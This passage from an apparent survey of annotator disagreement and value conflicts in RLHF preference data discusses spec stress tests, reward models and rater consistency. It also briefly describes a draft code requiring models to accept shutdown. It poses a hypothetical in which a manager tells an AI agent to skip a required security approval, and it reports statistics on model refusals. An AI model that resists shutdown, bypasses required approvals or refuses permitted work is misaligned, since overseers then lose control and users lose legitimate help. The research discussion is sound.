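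A priority weight also differs from the weights in the arithmetic with A and B, because the method records which answer is better on each principle but not by how much. Suppose an annotator gives caution and usefulness equal weight, and on a set of hostile prompts the cautious answer typically leads by 0.6 on caution and trails by 0.2 on usefulness. The annotator will pick the cautious answer nearly every time, and the method will give caution a much higher priority. On a set of harmless cooking questions, the same annotator might appear to put usefulness first. The priorities describe how a person resolved the conflicts in one dataset, and they may not carry over to another.

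The data are also sparse for some pairs of principles. At a conflict rate of 15% to 20%, the HH-RLHF test set has roughly 350 to 470 conflicting pairs of answers to cover 210 pairs of principles. Some pairs of principles never conflicted.

### Judging a single principle

The method depends on it being easier and more objective to judge answers by one principle than to judge which is better overall. This is clearly true for some principles. For example, anyone can check which answer is longer. But Buyl and colleagues concede that deciding whether an answer meets even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can also require discretion.

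In one case, GPT-4o compared two replies to a user who insisted that companies shouldn't hire mentally ill people because they are unreliable. One reply asked whether a person should be reliable in a job. The other argued at length that it's a bad idea to hire people with untreated mental health problems for certain jobs. GPT-4o judged that the long reply better followed the principle of providing information only when very confident. Someone could just as well argue that the short reply did, since it only asked a question and so gave no doubtful information.

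*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) gives a philosophical account of this difficulty, drawing on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Applying a general principle to a case means deciding which features of the case matter, what the principle requires there, and how it compares with other principles that apply. The principle's wording often settles none of these questions. Two people can accept "avoid harm", agree on every fact about the résumé, and still disagree over whether an exaggerated job history harms anyone enough to count.

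Only part of this is weighing. Working out what a principle requires is often comprehension, since its author may have had something definite in mind and could explain it. Deciding how much it counts against another principle is different, because the author may never have settled that. Razeghi suggests that annotators who go against a consensus are misreading or ignoring the principles. That description fits an annotator who made a mistake, but it assumes that GPT-4o read the principles correctly, and the example about mental illness gives some reason to doubt that.

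The stronger part of Razeghi's argument is that an audit of stored answers can miss some of these decisions. A preference dataset contains two fixed answers per prompt, but a model in use can also resolve a conflict between principles by asking a question, refusing, or giving a partial answer. Razeghi bounds the resulting error using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. If the stored answers to a prompt include no clarifying questions, but the model in use asks one 40% of the time, that distance is at least 0.4. An audit could then be wrong about the model's failure rate by 40 percentage points, for example if all of those questions were needless.

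Judges face the same problem when they apply general legal principles, and Buyl and colleagues use the comparison to work out what good discretion would look like. H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules don't settle some cases and that judges must then choose, though they should still treat like cases alike. Dworkin replied that principles bind judges even then, and that judges must find the balance that best fits the law as a whole. If Dworkin is right, a judge who understood the law well enough could discover how much each principle weighs, and weighing would be closer to comprehension.

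The argument is harder to apply to annotators than to judges. A judge has statutes, earlier decisions and written reasons, so a weighting can be assessed by how well it fits them. An annotator comparing two chatbot replies usually has only a short set of instructions and records a single label. Hart's demand for consistency can still expose careless weighing, but it doesn't determine which weights are right. An annotator who always puts caution first and one who always puts usefulness first are both consistent.

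### Orderings in writing

Developers can make some of these decisions for annotators by writing down which principles take priority. An unranked list still isn't neutral. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of training Claude with a constitution, a list of principles from which a model drew one each time it judged answers. If four principles on such a list favour answer A and one favours answer B, and each is equally likely to be drawn, about 80% of the judgments will go to A. Adding a second version of a principle would roughly double its influence, even if nobody intended that.

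Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, is a recent attempt to set a fixed order among values. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model has to accept being shut down and has to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft AI announced a public consultation on the draft (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026), and Microsoft intends it to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

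A ranking like this can prevent any gain in capability from making up for a loss of human control, however small, which is hard to do with weights. Suppose there are two ways of carrying out a task. Option X scores 0.99 on control and 0.20 on capability, and option Y scores 0.98 on control and 0.95 on capability. Even if control carries 90% of the weight, Y wins by 0.977 to 0.911. Control would need almost 99% of the weight for X to win. A strict ranking picks X because it scores higher on control.

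A strict ranking is attractive if small losses of control tend to add up, or if a model might overrate its own usefulness, but less so if X's lead of 0.01 is just measurement error. Taken literally, it lets the lower value count only when two options tie exactly on the higher one, which would rarely happen. Whoever applies it has to decide how close counts as a tie, which again requires judging how much control is worth.

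The ranking also needs interpretation. Say a company's rules require the security team to approve any change to a server, and a manager tells an AI agent to skip the approval because a customer is waiting. The ranking puts human control above finishing the task, but the manager and the security team are both human, so the developer has to add a rule about whose control comes first. Such gaps are easier to find in a written ordering than in thousands of unexplained labels, and outsiders can object to the order before the developer trains on it.

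### Testing a specification with conflicts

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) automated the search for gaps in model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. They started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier work had found in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other, along with versions in which the user already favored one of the values. In one request, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

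From more than 410,000 such requests, they identified a varied set of 300,000, with answers from 12 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale with example strategies, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then placed each answer on the scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 placements, for whichever of the two values has the larger standard deviation. Models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

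The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three LLM judges from different companies read the whole spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. An answer counted as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | At least one of five models failed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
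| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues reason that when five models take very different approaches, at least one should comply with a clear spec, so if all five fail, the spec may be at fault. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

The increase is smaller after accounting for the overall failure rate. When at least one model failed, all five failed about 4.6% of the time on random requests and about 6.2% of the time on requests that divided the OpenAI models. So disagreement mostly predicts that some model will fail, and only slightly raises the chance that the rest will fail with it. Still, one would expect all five to fail together less often when their answers vary, so the numbers are some evidence of a problem with the spec,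 though the examples are better evidence.

In some examples, the user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. The spec includes both a principle of assuming the user's best intentions and restrictions on harmful content. Answering risks breaking the restrictions, but refusing goes against the principle. A more capable model could estimate the danger better, but choosing whether to answer would still require knowing how much danger OpenAI was willing to accept to help an honest researcher.

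In another example, a company wants to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model's answer stressed fairness and another's stressed the market, and the judges found that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. It isn't obvious what an objective answer would be. A model could lay out both considerations without choosing between them, but deciding which considerations to include and how much space to give each involves some weighing.

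The researchers also cite a request for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, which all five OpenAI models refused to write. They see this as a conflict in the spec between being accurate and presenting any point on the spectrum of opinion, and they describe vaccine safety as increasingly contested. But public controversy doesn't make the essay's claim any more likely to be true. The remaining question, whether a model should write a persuasive case for a false claim when a user asks for one, is about values. The spec does seem to give conflicting guidance on it, since it tells models to write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising.

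A spec can also leave a choice open without contradicting itself. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't. The judges passed every answer. The spec worked as a gate, as in the idealised score, but gave no guidance on which of the passing answers was better. People who label such pairs would have to decide that themselves, and they often disagree about refusals anyway.

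### Judges who read the same rules differently

The three LLM judges had the same spec and still disagreed often. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and kappa across all three was 0.42. Human annotators in the early RLHF projects reached roughly the same level of agreement with far less guidance.

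Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different readings of the spec rather than to carelessness. In one case, a parent who doesn't want to teach evolution or climate change asks for a home science curriculum that still prepares the children for college. The model wrote a detailed curriculum without the two topics. o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately omitting well-established science violated the spec's requirement of factual accuracy.

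Both judges understood what the curriculum contained, and neither was wrong about the science. OpenAI could end this disagreement by adding a sentence about deliberate omissions to the spec, but it would have to choose between the parent's wishes and the children's education. OpenAI hasn't made that choice in the current spec, so reading it more carefully won't settle the disagreement.

No judge was consistently the strictest in the examples. A model was asked to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into slang and emojis, and it declined out of respect for the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal, reasoning that an assistant may push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had judged the curriculum more strictly, held that the family owned the story and could do what they liked with it. Correcting each judge for general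 harshness wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement.

When the rules don't settle which value should take priority, models from the same company often prioritize similar ones. On requests with high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. Gemini and Grok leaned towards emotional depth and critical thinking. For some values, such as business effectiveness, there was no clear difference between companies, but individual models still differed by a factor of up to 4.5.

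The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the requests were designed to be hard, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday conversations. The researchers also can't tell whether the differences come from pretraining text, preference labels, or the specs. But all the models were capable enough to understand the cloud-computing request. Whether each one gave the user the confident paragraph or insisted on a caveat depended on what it had learned to prioritize.

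## What annotators disagree about in preference datasets

Requests written to make values conflict show that such conflicts exist, but not how often they decide which of two ordinary answers people prefer. Measuring that requires several people to judge the same pair, but most public datasets either had one annotator per pair or included only a merged label. *Diverging Preferences* examines the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts came mostly from real conversations with chatbots.

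MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and either declared a tie or marked one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators gave each answer its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

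A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Significant preferences on both sides were less common. Of 500 MultiPref test pairs, 178 diverged, 74 of them with significant preferences on both sides. Of 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs, 147 diverged, 69 of them with significant preferences on both sides.

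### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers listed causes of disagreement while reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed on the causes. They agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes from two coders as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. With 50 to 100 pairs, a share near 40% has a margin of error of about 10 to 14 percentage points, so small differences between the figures mean little.

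The component column below applies the split between comprehension, values, taste and missing information, which the researchers didn't use.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Component | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste | The user may need the extra detail |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste | Little, unless the prompt asks for a format |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste | Matching a requested style is partly an instruction check |
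| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste (doubtful) | The right level depends on what the reader already knows |
| Task underspecification | 20% | 22% | Missing information | Little |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Comprehension | The seriousness of an error is partly a value question |
| Refusals over capabilities | 4% | 4% | Comprehension | Little |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% | Value tradeoff | The size of the danger is partly factual |
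| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% | Value tradeoff (doubtful) | Some refusals concern ability, not safety |
| One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% | Values or taste (doubtful) | Annotators may object to the tone or to the moral stance |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one pair can have several causes. For example, a long answer with headings and a short plain one differ in both verbosity and format. The refusal rows also overlap, since two give the reason for refusing and the other two describe which kinds of answer the annotators compared. Adding up the four taste rows would therefore overstate how much disagreement is about taste.

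Even so, the researchers estimate that taste and unclear requests, including factors such as verbosity, complexity and differing readings of the prompt, influenced more than 75% of disagreements. Errors played a part in 14% of diverging pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Contested refusals were rare in HelpSteer2, and none of its sampled disagreements was about safety. They affected at least 20% of diverging pairs in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The amount of value conflict in a dataset thus depends heavily on which prompts its makers chose.

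The list may also miss some value tradeoffs. It has no category for two helpful answers that differ in their balance of caution and respect, such as the two short antidepressant answers. A coder would have to label that pair as a difference in style or as an unclear request. The researchers would probably have added a category if such pairs had been common among the 200 they read first, but a few could easily have ended up in other categories.

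Errors may be more common than reported, because coders can miss them just as annotators do. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group of numbers, an element whose powers produce all the others. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator by itself, though factoring is a useful step. Annotators who know number theory might therefore agree on the first answer. The rest would have to choose on some other basis, such as readability, and a coder who also missed the mathematics would record the disagreement as one about style.

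### How reward models treat contested pairs

To see what reward models learn from contested pairs, the researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and on every individual vote. They then recorded the probability each model gave to whichever answer it scored higher:

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
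|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The models gave the response they scored higher about the same probability on contested pairs as on agreed ones. A probability well above 0.5 can be reasonable on a contested pair, since a 3–1 split among four annotators corresponds to 0.75. But the probabilities should still be lower than on pairs with a clear winner, and they barely were. Training on every vote lowered the probabilities on all pairs without better separating the two groups.

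When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it could mean that annotators disagree strongly or that they have no preference. Distributional reward models separate these cases by predicting a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. *Diverging Preferences* proposes a version that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. The difference between the two answers' scores then follows a bell curve, which is divided into regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training matches the area under the curve in each region to the share of annotators who gave that label.

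Suppose answer A leads answer B by 0.5 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that about 2% of annotators will significantly prefer A and almost none will significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 31% and 16%. A single-score model would give the same lead in both cases.

The researchers tested how well each model could identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair of this kind as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The mean-and-variance models scored 0.615 and 0.582, and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did. Another design,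 which predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate. These are real improvements, but a model with an AUROC of 0.6 still ranks the divisive pair below the other pair about 40% of the time.

LLM judges also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge did so in 73.8% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. A developer whose model refuses or asks for clarification as a matter of policy will therefore score lower, even where people disagree about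 the best policy. The researchers recommend removing contested prompts from general tests of ability, which makes the tests fairer but still leaves the developer to choose a policy.

### The reasons annotators write down

Annotators mention correctness in their explanations much more often than you would expect from the ten causes. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare pairs of HelpSteer2 answers and explain their choices. The researchers kept one explanation per pair, 6,618 in all, and used a language model to identify which qualities the annotators discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of explanations, correctness or completeness in 61.4%, coherence or clarity in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. Qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness came up in only 5.9%.

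These figures can be consistent with the ten causes because annotators' reasons for choosing an answer differ from the reasons they disagree. When every annotator notices that one answer is plainly false, correctness decides the choice and they agree. They are more likely to disagree when both answers are acceptable but differ in length. Wang and colleagues added to the contrast by dropping the pairs with the widest disagreement, then keeping only explanations from annotators who sided with the overall preference.

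The instructions also shaped the reasons. Annotators had to put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to search the internet when unsure of a fact. If two answers tied on everything else, they had to prefer the shorter one. Ten annotators who follow that last rule will all choose the shorter answer, even if half of them would rather read the longer one, so their agreement would be weak evidence of their tastes.

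Another instruction, to treat incomplete answers as less correct than complete ones, makes taste harder to distinguish from comprehension. An annotator who likes detail can call a short answer "incomplete", and the dataset will then contain a complaint about correctness where a coder might see a disagreement about length. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how much detail the user needed.

### Preferences that change with the dataset

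Both the list of causes and the list of qualities depend on categories that researchers chose. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in seven datasets without naming the patterns in advance. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. They used a language model to name the features from examples, and a regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

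People's preferences differ across datasets. On LMArena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Slang raised the win rate by 7 points on Reddit, but annotators disliked informality in HH-RLHF and in PRISM, a collection of conversations on values and controversial topics. Developers often mix such datasets for training, which may teach a model contradictory preferences.

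The contrast doesn't show that LMArena users and HH-RLHF annotators have opposite values. They saw different prompts and had different tasks, since part of HH-RLHF was about avoiding harm. Even a large effect can be hard to interpret. In Community Alignment, another dataset of conversations about values, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Some annotators may care little about the environment, but others may care and still dislike hearing about it when they asked for something else.

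PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations guided by values, but they measure different preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. On abortion, for example, one answer might give substantial information while another declines to discuss the subject. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice, or whether they recommend a luxury or a budget option.

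Before treating agreement between groups or countries as a sign of shared values, researchers need to check that the answers differed on the value in question. Suppose annotators in two countries compare two answers about marriage that both take a secular view. Religious and secular annotators might all pick the better-written one. They would agree across countries, but only because neither answer took a view that the religious annotators could prefer.

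The features recover only about 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, and they correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them. When annotators had explained their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, so their results can't be used to compare errors with taste as sources of disagreement.

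### A hundred raters for each conversation

With only three or four votes per pair, a lone dissenter is hard to tell from a large minority. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke unsafe replies. Raters answered questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

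Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, analysed a version with 112 raters. They counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater objected on any of five grounds, and averaged the ratings for each conversation. The median rater's correlation with this average was only 0.51, but the averages from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.95.

The second figure might seem to rule out noise, but a standard formula for the reliability of averages shows that it doesn't. If any two raters' scores correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n raters should correlate at

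nr/(1 + (n - 1)r)

With 56 raters in each half, a correlation of 0.95 between the halves implies that the correlation between two individual raters is about 0.25. A single rater should then correlate at about 0.50 with the average of a very large group, and an average of three raters at about 0.71. Movva and colleagues found 0.51 and 0.72. These results fit raters who share a weak common signal and also differ individually. Averaging cancels the individual differences whether they come from carelessness or firm conviction, so the high correlation shows only that another large group of similar people would produce nearly the same average.

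Raters' backgrounds explain some of the disagreement between individuals. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of DICES in which white men were more likely to rate conversations as safe. But people within a group also differ widely. Movva and colleagues correlated each rater's scores with GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups defined by race and gender, so knowing a rater's group does little to predict how closely that person will agree with GPT-4. Each group had too few raters to rule out differences between the groups' averages.

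GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most human raters rated unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. Movva and colleagues see this as a disagreement over whether chatbots should give such advice at all. With 112 raters, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the raters may have had different instructions from GPT-4, since Aroyo and colleagues didn't publish the raters' guidelines in full. The "unsafe" label also combines answers to separate safety questions, so it can reflect an objection to a false claim or to a political stance.

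### Asking the same person twice

A more direct way to separate stable differences from noise is to show people the same choice again. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly relatives depended on them. The larger of the two studies had ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers analysed responses from the 52 people who completed enough of them. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in varying positions to make repeats harder to spot.

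In three of these cases, participants chose the same patient more than 99% of the time and almost never changed their minds. The other three divided people. In the closest case, choices split 52.9% to 47.1%, yet the average participant made their own usual choice 86.4% of the time. Allowing for variation among participants, a person would give the same answer on two occasions about 80% of the time. Two different people would agree only about half the time, so most of the disagreement in this case was stable.

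Haste didn't seem to explain the remaining instability. The researchers excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, and in the three divisive cases people took longer over choices that departed from their usual one. Participants were also less consistent when the two patients scored similarly under weights inferred from the participant's other choices, and people can waver between nearly balanced priorities without being careless. Still, many participants dropped out before completing enough sessions, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious than typical annotators.

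Comparisons of chatbot answers seem to be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used personal information about them and one that didn't. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

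These participants had written the questions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted, but about a third of their preferences had changed three days later. Some may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. But if annotators in other datasets are similarly unstable, some of the apparent disagreement between them comes from inconsistency in each person's own judgments.

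Annotators in PRISM also sometimes rate identical answers differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which one annotator rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings. In 44 of those pairs, the exchanges were identical. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

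Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion, and another 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But the researchers distinguish these two categories mainly by the content of the prompt. They assume, for instance, that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. The counts are therefore better evidence of which prompts people rated inconsistently than of what those people were thinking. They also exclude consistent ratings, so they don't show that most annotations lack a real preference.

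Annotators can also be inconsistent because they don't understand what they are rating. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference that the wording created. But the annotator could have held one firm view about sabotage and not understood the second request.

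Repeating a question can also miss differences in how annotators interpret it. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass a consistency test and keep disagreeing, even if they would agree once told which meaning to use. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect such differences.

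### Unreliable annotators or consistent minorities

With several votes per pair, researchers can try to estimate which annotators are reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, using the two datasets that *Diverging Preferences* studied. Their method assumes that each pair has a hidden true label: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It guesses these labels from the votes, estimates how often each annotator matches them, and uses those estimates to improve the guesses, repeating until the results settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

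The method inferred ties in 29.0% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 12.3% under simple averaging, and in 31.9% of HelpSteer2 pairs, compared with 11.7%. The researchers left these pairs out of training. Models trained this way usually did better on two benchmarks of chatbot answers. A Llama model's win rate on one of them, Arena-Hard, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the win rate of a Qwen model trained with the same underlying method fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

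These gains suggest that removing or down-weighting contested pairs can help, but they don't show that the dissenters were wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer lists and 30% always prefer paragraphs. Everyone is consistent, but the majority's votes will largely determine the inferred truth, so people who prefer paragraphs will appear unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that their hidden label isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but it would affect this minority in much the same way as if it were. The benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they use an LLM judge to pick winners, and such judges also tend to favor one side where annotators disagree.

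The reliability scores for HelpSteer2 also can't show whether any particular annotator was careless, because the public data don't identify individuals. Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position on the list of votes as one person, which produced six "annotators" from a workforce of roughly 1,000. The scores may reflect differences in how the data were arranged.

A fairer test is whether an annotator's past choices predict their later ones. In their study of seven datasets, Movva and colleagues used a few choices from each Community Alignment annotator to learn that person's weights for subjective features. These weights improved predictions of choices left out of the training data. Random mistakes wouldn't improve predictions, so at least some differences between these annotators were consistent. But a consistent difference doesn't necessarily reflect values, since a person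 can consistently prefer short paragraphs or misread a term.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the majority verdict. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. The rating scale could explain part of the link, because someone who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a filter meant to remove noise could unintentionally make a model stricter.

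### What a split or a unanimous vote can show

Suppose two annotators compare two answers to a patient's question about antidepressants, one telling the patient to see a doctor and the other leaving the choice to the patient. If they disagree about which is better, we can't tell from their votes whether they differ in values, taste or guesses about the patient. Either annotator might also choose differently next week. Researchers could give both annotators the same medical history for the patient, rewrite the two answers in the same style, and repeat the question after a few days. If the annotators still disagreed and could explain which risks mattered more to them, a difference in values would be a much more likely explanation than it was after the first vote.

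Agreement between annotators needs similar checks. Suppose three annotators compare the friendlier but false antidepressant answer with an accurate, duller one. Each has a 60% chance of missing the false claim about withdrawal, and chooses the false answer if and only if they miss it. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will choose the false answer about 65% of the time. All three will choose it about 22% of the time, and the dataset will record a unanimous preference. Unanimous votes for the false answer will be more common if its confident tone misleads all three, because their mistakes will no longer be independent.

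## Which parts improve with better information and larger models

Researchers can give more information to two annotators who disagree and see whether either changes their judgment. They can also make a reward model larger, or train it on more comparisons, and see which of its judgments become more accurate. If comprehension and values are separate components, both interventions should improve comprehension, but some differences over values should remain.

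### Beliefs behind a preference

A preference can depend on an unstated factual belief. With equal weights on protection and respect, the your-choice answer about antidepressants scored 0.75 and the see-your-doctor answer scored 0.65, but this assumed that the your-choice answer scored 0.6 on protection. An annotator who believes that many readers would skip the advice to reduce the dose gradually might give it 0.3 instead, which would lower its total to 0.60, below the see-your-doctor answer. Two annotators with identical weights would then disagree, and a study of what readers do could resolve their disagreement.

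Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied beliefs of this kind, though the people in their study compared an AI agent's paths rather than chatbot answers. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long road well away from it. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, and someone who expects mistakes should prefer the long one, even if both care equally about speed and safety. When the researchers used simple prompts to change what people believed about the agent's abilities, people's preferences changed significantly.

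The annotator's belief about the agent's ability matters because the agent learns from the annotator's preference. Suppose a risky route leads to a choice that gains the agent one point if it chooses correctly and loses one if it doesn't, while a safe route is worth nothing. The risky route is better only if the agent would choose correctly more than half the time. An annotator who wrongly believes it would will teach the agent to take a route it can't handle. Anyone judging whether an AI agent should ask permission before deleting files must similarly guess how often it makes mistakes.

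In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues kept the goal fixed and changed how they asked about it. People compared short stretches of a vehicle's route in a game where each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. Suppose one stretch collects coins while heading away from the goal, and another heads straight for the goal without reaching it. The first has more points so far, but the second shows better decisions. Someone who knows the rules perfectly could still choose either, depending on whether they take the question to be about points so far or the quality of the decisions.

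The researchers tried showing people the relevant calculation, training them to apply one standard, and rewording the question. Showing the calculation and training both brought people's choices close to whichever standard the researchers targeted. Rewording had a significant effect only in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to follow one of the standards, perhaps because the procedure had tired them.

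People can therefore change a preference without changing their values. But the researchers could push people towards either of two standards, so the agreement they produced doesn't show that either standard is correct. In *DeepFact*, by contrast, specialists corrected their verdicts after reading evidence about the claims themselves. A rule about what to count can produce just as much agreement as such evidence without giving people any information about the answers.

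### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models keep improving as they get larger and are trained on more comparisons. The researchers needed far more comparisons than annotators could supply, so they used votes from online forums. For each question, they picked two replies at random and treated the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred.

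The first experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. StackExchange, a group of specialist question-and-answer forums, gave better results than Reddit or Quora on every group of tests. A model trained only on its mathematics board did almost as well as one trained on the whole site, even at predicting which answers chatbot users would vote for. This suggests that the model had learned to recognise general qualities, such as relevance and correctness, rather than the tastes of mathematicians.

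The researchers then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked their loss on 12 test sets. The loss is the average Bradley-Terry penalty, so lower is better.

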